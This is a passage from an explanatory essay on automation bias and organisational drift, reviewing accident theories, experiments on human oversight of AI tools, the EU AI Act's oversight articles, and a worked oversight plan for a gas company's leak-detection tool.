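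The Army became less cautious after its success in the Gulf War, as did companies and regulators after every earlier crew had survived blocked speed probes. Staff, by contrast, stop responding to sepsis alerts because the alerts are usually wrong. A manager who knows only that people have stopped checking can't tell whether past success or frequent errors made them stop.

Warnings usually reached someone with authority. Hawley argued his case with Patriot's developers, Miller emailed Uber's executives, and Air France had its crews' reports of icing. Gettysburg comes closest to an exception, because crew members did not properly report the equipment failures up the chain of command. The other three organisations had the warning but did too little, or had too little time, so a better reporting channel would not have been enough. Managers also receive many warnings about things that never happen,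 and investigators naturally quote the ones that came true.

Patriot's automatic mode came from a system built for nuclear war, and the first version of Epic's sepsis model performed much worse at Michigan than the vendor had reported. But VioGén, the Allegheny tool and Uber's car were all operating in the places they were built for.

Workload makes proper checking impossible for someone reviewing hundreds of agent actions, and nearly impossible for a crew facing a salvo of missiles. But Vasquez had too little to do, and Allegheny's screeners apparently had time to read the records, so more time is not a complete remedy. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Stein (2026) expects that even in nuclear safety reviews lasting months, reviewers will grow used to an accurate AI tool and assume that a colleague has checked it. This is a forecast, since regulators have barely begun to use such tools.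 Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier research disagrees on whether workload, inexperience and time pressure consistently increase automation bias.

### How organisations drift

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Jens Rasmussen (1997) explained how a series of ordinary decisions might lead managers to make checking impossible, though few intend to. He pictured work as a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the company fails financially; beyond the second, the workload becomes unacceptable; and beyond the third, an accident can happen. People are free to vary how they work inside this space, and they keep trying small changes. Managers push for lower costs, while workers look for ways to save effort. Both pressures move the work away from the first two boundaries and towards the third.

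People notice when money runs short or they are exhausted, but the point at which work becomes unsafe is harder to see. In an organisation with several layers of defence, someone can breach one layer without any visible effect. Whether a shortcut is safe also depends on shortcuts that people in other departments have taken.

Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. The ship carried added equipment, overloaded trucks and too many passengers. Managers had put the crew under time pressure and moved the ship to a route with a different berth, which changed how the crew docked. Each decision made sense to the people who made it, but none of them could see the whole situation.

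Rasmussen concluded that if someone had prevented the immediate cause of such an accident, another would very likely have set it off later. Nobody can test this on an accident that has already happened. The theory also has to explain why most companies under pressure to cut costs don't have disasters. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift in various scenarios. This shows that the theory is internally consistent, but it is not evidence about real companies.

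The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a kind of drift that depends less on cutting corners. She studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she expected to find managers who had broken the rules under pressure to launch. But she told Times Higher Education that the supposed violations were "completely consistent with NASA rules".

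NASA had known for years about a problem with the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas inside the booster rockets. After each flight, engineers worked out what had gone wrong and fixed it, and the next shuttle came back safely. Reviewers judged the seals each time against what the previous review had accepted, so the standard slipped without anyone deciding to lower it. Before Challenger's last launch, engineers advised against flying below 53°F, but they had too little data to persuade the managers, and the shuttle launched at 36°F.

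Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in her 1996 book. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and the investigation board, which she had joined, reached similar findings. Those findings support her theory better than another explanation of Challenger would have.

The icing incidents before Air France 447 fit her account well, because each safe landing seemed to confirm that the existing procedure was enough. Uber fits it less well, because its self-driving unit had no formal safety plan and so no standard to drift away from. Rasmussen's theory better explains Uber's change to one operator, since the company wanted more test cars on the road.

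### Perrow and the high-reliability researchers

Rasmussen and Vaughan leave open whether a well-run organisation could stop the drift. The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that for some technologies even good organisation would not be enough. He developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the accident. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve stuck open, and other valves, left closed after a test two days earlier, blocked the backup supply. The operators had no direct reading of a crucial water level. They thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps.

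Perrow called a system interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled if one failure leads to the next before people can understand it and step in. He argued that accidents are inevitable in systems with both properties. Adding safeguards may not help, because they make the system more complicated and encourage people to take risks. Challenger's backup O-rings reassured the people who decided to launch, but a backup failed along with its primary seal.

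Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that in the mid-1980s researchers at Berkeley began to study organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents. The researchers called these high-reliability organisations, and their examples included air traffic control and aircraft carriers. These organisations paid close attention to small failures, distrusted simple explanations and relied on experienced people on the front line. The political scientist Scott Sagan, quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019), wrote that these researchers believe well-designed organisations can be "significantly more rational and effective than can individuals".

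Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, complain that proponents of the two theories argue mostly by citing examples. For example, Sagan collected alarming near misses with nuclear weapons. None led to an accidental detonation, so a reader can take them as proof of either luck or strong defences.

They also find that Perrow's categories predict accidents poorly. He classed aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, but both have very good safety records. He put manufacturing among the safer systems, although many refineries and chemical plants have high accident rates. Perrow admitted that he might have judged how tightly coupled an industry was partly by how often it had accidents, which would make the theory circular.

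Leveson and colleagues deny that the high-reliability studies show good organisation overcoming tight coupling. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and plenty of space between aircraft. The researchers studied aircraft carriers in peacetime, when crews had many ways to delay or divert a flight.

The Gettysburg shootdown shows that a carrier's strike group can fail in combat. A defender of high-reliability theory could say that the group had trained together too little to count as highly reliable. That may be true, but no accident can count against the theory if an organisation stops counting as highly reliable whenever it has one.

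To settle the dispute, researchers would have to score the complexity and coupling of many plants from their designs, without knowing their accident records. They would then score how well each plant was run and compare accident rates among plants with the same hazard. Perrow would be largely right if good organisation made little difference in the complex, tightly coupled plants. If it greatly reduced accidents there, the case for high reliability theory would be much stronger, although Perrow could still say that a few were inevitable.

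*Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) found that there had been very few tests of the theory since Perrow's book appeared in 1984. Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, examined 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found that their available resources were related to how often they accidentally released hazardous substances. Wolf suggests that tight coupling can result from managers' budget decisions as well as from the industrial process. Despite the paper's title, this gives some support to both sides of the debate over the theory, because managers who can tighten coupling by cutting a budget can presumably loosen it by spending more.

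Seventy refineries over five years also provide only 350 refinery-years of evidence. If a disaster happened once in 1,000 refinery-years, a study of that size would include about 0.35 disasters on average. Researchers therefore have to count smaller releases, which may have different causes.

### The moral crumple zone

After Three Mile Island, newspapers blamed the operators. A presidential commission found systemic problems but still wrote that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been minor. Elish uses this case and Air France 447 to explain what she calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest the accident absorbs the blame despite having had limited control, and people still regard the technology as sound.

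Aviation rules make it more likely that the pilot will be blamed when a handover from the autopilot goes wrong. American regulations hold the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft. Under the certification rules, an autopilot has worked correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the failure can only be classed as pilot error, because the rules have no category for a badly designed handover.

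Operators are not always blamed for accidents involving computers. In the 1980s the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave at least six patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The operators could not have known about the fault unless a patient complained of pain, and investigators had traced it to the manufacturer before the story became widely known. Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents. She also thinks it matters whether the operator could see that something was wrong.

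In the Uber case, the operator, Vasquez, was convicted of a crime, but the company was not. She could have watched the road and braked, however, so "limited control" only partly describes her position. In the Air France 447 case, a French court eventually convicted both Air France and Airbus in 2026. The captain of the Gettysburg lost his command, but the investigation also criticised people well above him.

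Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue that people who supervise tools in high-stakes work have a duty to use their own judgement. If they follow a tool without checking easily available contrary evidence, they may be negligent. If they see the evidence and follow the tool anyway, the tool's usual accuracy is not a sufficient excuse, because their job is to judge the particular case. Jovchevski and colleagues make an exception when bad design or an unreasonable workload makes the evidence practically inaccessible.

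Institutions can make it risky to disagree with an automated tool. Doctors who depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, an American prescribing tool, risk being labelled "overprescribers" and could even lose their licences. They may therefore follow the tool even if they don't trust it.

These duties don't conflict with Elish's argument, because an operator's fault doesn't necessarily reduce the employer's. An operator's share of the blame depends on what they could have seen and done. By that standard, Vasquez deserves more blame than the sailors on watch aboard Gettysburg.

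### Organisations with the same conditions and no accident

People studied most of these cases because something had gone wrong, which makes it hard to tell a cause from a condition that is also common where nothing goes wrong. Too much else had changed for the Patriot shootdowns to isolate the effect of training and institutional culture, although Stein says they do. Research on high-reliability organisations has the opposite bias. If researchers visit only safe organisations, they can't know whether those that have accidents share the same good habits.

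Local testing of hospital tools shows how much the missing comparison matters. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a survey in which 47.4 per cent of hospitals had not assessed the accuracy of their AI tools. Even if testing made no difference, investigators of a serious failure would therefore find that the hospital had not tested the tool almost half the time. Five failures at five different hospitals, none of which had tested its tool, would be stronger evidence. This would happen by chance only about once in 42 times (0.474⁵), provided nobody had selected those failures because the hospitals had skipped testing.

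The same review cites another survey in which 70.7 per cent of hospitals that had adopted such tools assessed their accuracy, so untested tools may be less common than the first figure suggests. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* also reports that few hospitals evaluate models on their own data. These studies measure how often hospitals use such tools without testing them, but not whether patients fare worse in those hospitals.

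Other recent research measures working conditions more directly, but among individual employees. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* reports a survey of 239 nurses at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania, in early 2025. About 27 per cent tended to trust AI too much, 41 per cent had balanced trust and 32 per cent resisted it. Alert fatigue was the factor most strongly linked to a nurse's intention to override alerts. Moral distress accounted for part of this link, and that part was weaker among nurses who reported more psychological safety, meaning they felt able to speak up in their team without being punished.

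The survey measured nurses' intentions rather than their behaviour, and only at one point in time. Alert fatigue may make nurses want to override alerts, but nurses who already dislike AI may also find its alerts more tiring. All the nurses worked for the same hospital, so the survey can't be used to compare employers' policies. It does show that trust in AI can vary widely within one organisation, so an employer's general policy can't fully explain it.

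*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) states that organisations encourage overreliance when they treat AI as authoritative, but it takes this claim from earlier work and does not measure the effect. A hospital group could test the claim by randomly assigning its wards to one of two policies. Some wards would treat the tool's advice as the default and require staff to justify any departure from it. In the others, staff would record their own judgement before seeing the advice. Reviewers who did not know which ward a case came from could then count how often staff followed wrong advice and how often they rejected good advice.

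## Which organisational routines reduce the problems

A manager who has to introduce a tool next month can't wait a year or more for a randomised trial across hospital wards, so she has to choose among routines with very uneven evidence. In the table, evidence is experimental if researchers randomly assigned people to different conditions, observational if they compared what people or organisations were already doing, and expert judgement if it rests on the reasoning of people who know the work. These grades describe only the kind of evidence, so a routine with experimental evidence may still not work.

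| Routine | Evidence | Main cost | How it becomes a formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to automate | Expert judgement | A few weeks before purchase | Managers write the reasons after choosing the tool |
| Local testing | Observational | Months of delay, and staff to confirm the right answers | No result would stop the purchase |
| Staffing to match the checking load | Experimental on workload, none on staff numbers | Wages | The plan covers average hours but not busy ones |
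| Training with planted failures | Experimental, but small | Preparing cases, time off the job | Trainees meet the same failure every year |
| Practice without the tool | Observational | Slower work and a few more errors | Staff switch off only part of the automation |
| Deciding before seeing the advice | Experimental, with conflicting results | Extra time on every case | People enter a quick guess |
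| Second review | Experimental, mostly discouraging | Up to a second salary | The second person signs what the first approved |
| Low-cost overrides | Experimental, but thin | Staff also reject good advice | The button is easy, but a manager queries each use |
| Review of override records | Expert judgement | Finding out who was right | Managers count overrides and stop there |
| Incident reporting | Observational | People to read and answer reports | Reports arrive and nothing changes |
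| Authority to switch the tool off | Expert judgement | Lost output, a manual fallback | Nobody can do the work without the tool |

### Before the tool goes live

Before deciding to automate a job, an organisation should write a page on how well people do the job now, what the tool would have to achieve, and who would notice if it failed. The designers Bainbridge described skipped the last question. Nobody seems to have compared organisations that write such a page with those that don't, but writing one takes little effort.

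Local testing has better support. Michigan's test of the first Epic sepsis model showed how much a tool's accuracy at a buyer's site can differ from the vendor's figure. Testing can reveal such differences, although no study has shown that hospitals that test their tools harm fewer patients. An organisation with many sites can also study how staff respond to a tool by introducing it at some sites before others, in random order. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) reports a British trial of this general kind, which randomly assigned groups instead of individual patients.

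Staffing is mostly a calculation in which managers multiply the number of outputs by the minutes each check takes, then compare the result with the hours available in the busiest part of the week. Duke's hospital made this calculation when it set its sepsis threshold. Experiments support the reasoning, since people caught more failures when monitoring was their only task, and testers refused fewer dangerous commands as requests accumulated. But none of these experiments varied the number of staff, so managers can't use them to determine how many people are enough.

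### Training with failures, and the West Point cadets

In the spacecraft experiment, students who had seen the aid miss faults during training were far better at catching its first real miss, but no better at catching a wrong diagnosis. Trainers therefore need to include both kinds of failure and vary them from year to year. Warnings and instructions to check helped less in the early experiments.

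*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) suggests that broader education might also help. The study compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age who had been to university. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then saw advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

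In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 20 times in 516 (3.9 per cent) and the public 143 times in 1,592 (9.0 per cent). Those totals include rounds with correct advice. For rounds with wrong advice, the study's adjusted estimates are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

The study can't show that training caused this difference, as its authors partly accept. Nobody assigned people to West Point at random, and the academy chooses its students. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. The cadets took the survey in 2025, whereas the public sample, from nine countries, took it in 2022. No statistical adjustment can separate the effect of being a cadet from that of the three-year gap, because every cadet took the later survey.

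The groups also differed in skill. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The study adjusted for practice scores, sex, age and knowledge of AI, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. West Point could find out more by randomly choosing which cadets take its AI classes in the first term and testing all cadets before the second term.

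The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44 and 45 per cent of rounds. These figures are hard to interpret because the totals match the number of all easy rounds with AI advice, so they seem to include people who already had the right answer and had nothing to change.

In an experiment with random assignment, cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still in testing. The description made almost no difference to members of the public. So it may be worth telling trained staff how thoroughly a tool has been tested, provided the description is true.

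Only observational evidence supports practising without the tool. Airline pilots with more recent practice flew better by hand, and radiologists in the Swedish screening trial kept up their detection rate while doing about half their sessions without AI. *Chest auscultation* (Melbye, Rudebeck and Pasterkamp, 2026), an essay on AI stethoscopes, suggests a less demanding kind of practice, in which doctors compare what they hear with the program's interpretation. This suggestion rests on expert judgement, and it depends on doctors listening properly before they look at the screen.

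### Deciding before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think at the moment of decision. In the most common version, people give their own answer before they see the tool's. Two experiments on this version had conflicting results.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues asked 48 people to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026). The paper calls them physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. All read that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation. Half saw its recommendation before hearing each recording. The other half listened, answered and rated their confidence, then saw the recommendation and could revise their answer.

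The 40 recordings came in four blocks of ten. The participants did not know that the AI was right on 90 per cent of the first block, 60 per cent of the second, 50 per cent of the third and none of the fourth. In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something had gone wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. Forming a view before seeing the advice showed no sign of the benefit the researchers had predicted. In the last block, people who did so got 52 per cent right, while those who saw the advice first got 65 per cent right. This gap may be due to chance, because scores varied widely and each group had only 24 people. If the two procedures were equally good, a gap this large would arise about one time in 11.

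Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when asked directly about changes in the system. In the group that answered first, people's confidence in their unaided answers fell from block to block, although the answers got no worse. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI.

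The decline was much faster than it would be in most real faults, and it always followed the same order. The mismatched pictures may also have confused people in the last block. A doctor at work would have a patient to examine, but also less time.

The earlier experiment was more encouraging. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, had 199 online workers look at photographs of meals, pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some people saw its advice and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they had to answer first, click to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it.

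| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance but didn't improve overall performance, and people without AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. People found the forcing designs more complex. The better they did with a design when the AI was wrong, the less they tended to trust and like that design. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most, so an employer might see less improvement among the staff who most need it.

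These results conflict less than they seem to. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference among their three designs, and most of their evidence is for the three combined, so it supports few conclusions about answering first in particular. Their AI's mistakes were also easy to see, because it overlooked a starchy food in plain view. A heart murmur is harder to check by listening again. Answering first may help mainly when people can find the AI's error by checking again. Researchers could test this by giving the same people some errors that are easy to check and some that are hard.

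Answering before seeing the tool's advice gives the organisation a record of what people thought without the tool, even if it doesn't improve decisions. Suppose doctors working alone are right on 80 recordings in 100, and their mistakes are unrelated to the tool's. If the tool is 90 per cent accurate, they will disagree with it on about 26 of the 100. If its accuracy falls to 50 per cent, they will disagree on about 50. Individual doctors may not notice the change, but a hospital that pools everyone's first answers would see it quickly. Schlicker and colleagues also think that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy doctor to spot a malfunction.

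### Second reviewers and the price of disagreeing

If one reviewer catches half of a tool's errors and a second catches half of the rest, together they catch 75 per cent. If the second only confirms the first's decisions, they catch 50 per cent, no more than one reviewer would alone. The second reviewer therefore needs to see the evidence before the first one's verdict and have time set aside to examine it. In Skitka's experiment, partners who also had multiplication problems to do made no measurable difference. Crew resource management teaches people to challenge a colleague, but a partner who hasn't examined the evidence has no basis for doing so.

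A program can be the second reviewer. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of chest X-rays that may show air trapped around a lung, found that such a program helped emergency specialists as well as junior doctors in subtle cases. When the second reviewer is a person, most organisations can provide a second check only for the decisions with the worst consequences.

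An override is easy when it takes about as long as accepting the advice. Extra effort discouraged corrections in the experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, but it doesn't always prevent them, since Allegheny's screeners often overrode their tool despite the approval rule. An organisation can ask for a one-line reason afterwards, which takes seconds and makes the records far more useful. An easy override also makes it easier to reject good advice, and that drawback is harder to control.

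### Records, reports and the off switch

A useful review of override records takes one random sample of cases in which staff overrode the tool and another in which they followed it, and checks whether each decision was right. Reviewing only the overrides will teach staff that following the tool is the safe choice. De-Arteaga and colleagues made a similar comparison using Allegheny's records and learned which errors screeners were catching. No one has tested whether monthly reviews of this kind improve decisions.

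Incident reporting captures events that are missing from the records, such as a near miss that someone corrected before it was logged. Aviation has the longest experience with it. The usual weakness, as with Air France's icing reports, is that a report does no good until someone with time and authority has analysed it. Other safeguards changed over the same decades, so it is impossible to tell from aviation's safety record how much reporting contributed.

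The person on shift should be able to switch the tool off without asking anyone, much as Uber's employees, after the Tempe crash, could ask for testing to stop. A formal safety management system would record who has this authority and what happens once the tool is off. But someone who hasn't noticed a fault won't use the switch, and few people in the heart-sound study noticed one. The organisation also needs to track a measure such as disagreement and have someone investigate when it rises.

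### What the EU AI Act will require

The European Union has put several of these routines into law for "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes many tools used in employment, education and essential services. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers, the companies that develop such systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, bring it to a safe halt, and remain aware of automation bias, which the law mentions by name.

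For systems that identify people by their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police and border authorities if they consider it disproportionate.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and report serious incidents. If it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

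Neither article applies yet. The rules for stand-alone systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but nine days before then the European Union published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law covers. The regulation also softened a separate duty, so organisations will have to take measures to support their employees' understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

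Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the law requires the provider to make overseers aware of automation bias, although the deployer controls their workload, training and working conditions. A provider might comply by adding a notice to the screen, but the laboratory results on warnings suggest this would achieve little. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the law should require measures that work, and that technical standards should refer to current research.

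Enforcement will be difficult because one bad decision seldom proves automation bias, and often nobody can say for certain what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who might check the time stamps on a series of decisions to see whether the overseer had time to read each file. The logs would help with this if the deployer still has them.

### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

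In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2022; not the Green who criticised the NTSB) thinks these policies can do harm. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents, including some on the Allegheny tool, and found that they rarely cited evidence that people could do the required oversight. He argues that most research suggests people can't do it reliably.

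If Green is right, a rule that permits an algorithm as long as a person has the final say gives a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a poor tool because someone is checking it, then blame that person when the tool fails. According to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he also said that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

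Green would still allow algorithms and human oversight, but he wants an agency to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, with evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

One reply to Green is that partial oversight can still be worth having. Allegheny's screeners corrected many wrong scores. In the last three blocks of the heart-sound study, people did better than the failing AI, although they did worse than they would have done without it. Both cases show that oversight can help, but they don't refute Green's claim that it is unreliable, which the heart-sound study supports.

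Defenders of the AI Act can also say that it doesn't depend on oversight alone. Article 14 is meant for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, so a badly flawed tool should already have failed those requirements. Article 26 requires employers to give overseers authority and support, which should make it harder to put all the blame on the overseer. Both arguments depend on enforcement, which can't begin for these systems until December 2027.

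Green's remedy is also untested. Agencies could learn to write justifications that satisfy a review board, much as managers write a business case for a tool they have already chosen. But his demand for evidence in advance is sound, and an organisation can meet it without waiting for a law by giving the future overseers cases with known errors and counting how many they catch. If they catch few, the organisation shouldn't count them as a safeguard.

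### Changing the tool or removing the person

When overseers catch few errors, it may be easier to change what they oversee. A hospital can raise an alert threshold, and a software company can have a program block dangerous commands. In Anthropic's test, such a program stopped far more of these commands than people did. These changes don't depend on anyone's attention late in a shift, but somebody has to test them for new errors, such as missed patients or blocked work.

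A more radical option is to let the tool decide alone. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, an AI program identified every confirmed case of a severely narrowed heart valve, whereas cardiologists working alone had misdiagnosed 20.6 per cent. With its advice, they worked faster and agreed with one another more, but their diagnoses changed little, especially among the most experienced. Most of the program's benefit was lost because the cardiologists disregarded its advice.

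The heart-sound study allows a rough estimate of how often an AI must fail before having a person make the final decision improves accuracy overall. When the AI was 90 per cent accurate, people using it were right 81 per cent of the time, about 9 percentage points below the AI alone. When the AI was always wrong, they were still right 58 per cent of the time, 58 points above the AI alone. If those were the only two states, having a person decide would improve average accuracy only if the AI failed completely more than about one-eighth of the time (8.55 ÷ (8.55 + 58.33) = 0.13).

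No hospital would keep a tool that failed that often. But the estimate treats all mistakes as equally harmful, comes from ten recordings per block, and assumes that nobody else would notice the failure. A hospital that monitored the tool and could stop it within a day would need the doctor even less. Without monitoring, a broken tool could harm patients for months, and removing the doctor would be reckless.

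Letting a tool decide alone is easiest to defend when people can notice its errors quickly and reverse them. Wrongly closing a valve on a hospital's gas supply does not fit either condition well. In the EU, organisations will also have to ensure that people can intervene in high-risk AI systems once Article 14 of the AI Act applies.

### A plan for the gas company

Suppose the gas company could introduce its leak-detection tool again. Its six controllers cover 90 eight-hour shifts a month, with one controller on each shift. Without the tool, they find 42 of the 50 leaks that occur each month. The company records this figure, decides that the tool must help them find at least 47, and names the engineer who can cancel the purchase.

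The tool runs silently for three months and sorts 15,000 patterns. These include 150 leaks that repair crews later confirm, of which the tool misses three. Its real miss rate could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 5.7 per cent, so the test rules out a very high miss rate but doesn't measure it precisely. Two of the three missed leaks are among the 10 per cent of "normal" patterns that the tool scored as most leak-like.

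Opening every "normal" trace would take 162 hours a month at two minutes each, a full-time job that would turn up about one leak. The controllers therefore open only that top tenth. The whole plan takes this much time:

| Work | Calculation | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| Checking alerts | 148 alerts × 15 minutes | 37 |
| Opening the most leak-like "normal" traces | 485 traces × 2 minutes | 16 |
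| Planted test cases | 48 cases × 5 minutes | 4 |
| Practice without the tool | 6 controllers × 2 hours | 12 |
| Calling in a second controller | 9 shifts × 2 hours | 18 |
| Reviewing overrides, missed leaks and reports | 3 people × 4 hours | 12 |
| Total | | 99 |

The company would have to check the alerts anyway, so the extra work is the other 62 hours, about two-fifths of a full-time job. The checks and test cases take less than 40 minutes on an average shift, but a controller may not have that time on a busy Friday. A controller with two crews on the phone can therefore call in a colleague without asking a manager.

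Half of the 48 planted cases are old leaks labelled "normal", placed among the traces that controllers are supposed to open. The other half are harmless patterns labelled "leak". The screen shows that a case was planted as soon as the controller has decided on it, before any valve moves. Testing pauses while a crew is dealing with a real leak.

After three months there are 72 cases of each kind. If the controllers have caught 36 of the 72 hidden leaks, their true detection rate is probably between 38 and 62 per cent. Each controller has had only 12 hidden leaks, too few to judge individuals by, so the company reports results for the team. The planted leaks also make leaks more common in those traces, which probably keeps people more alert.

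In the monthly practice session, each controller labels 40 recent patterns without the tool, then rehearses a busy hour in which it is down or wrong. The company compares the resulting 240 labels with the tool's. If the controllers and the tool usually disagree on 15 per cent of patterns, that figure will vary by four or five points from month to month by chance. An engineer looks for a fault if it jumps by ten points.

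Any controller can switch the tool off. Reading all the patterns by hand then takes nearly two hours a shift, so the second controller comes in. Switching it off also leads to about one more missed leak every four days, because controllers miss eight a month without the tool instead of one. The company therefore investigates if it confirms four missed leaks in a month, which would happen by chance only about once in four years. If the number goes above eight, the controllers would do better without the tool, so it is switched off until someone has repaired it.

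The company can also use the planted cases to judge whether opening the "normal" traces is worth the time. If two-thirds of the tool's misses are in that top tenth and the controllers catch half of them, they find about four extra leaks a year, and each takes nearly 50 hours to find. If they catch only one in ten, each extra leak takes about 240 hours. The company should then stop asking controllers to check these traces, and either lower the tool's alert threshold or buy a second detector.
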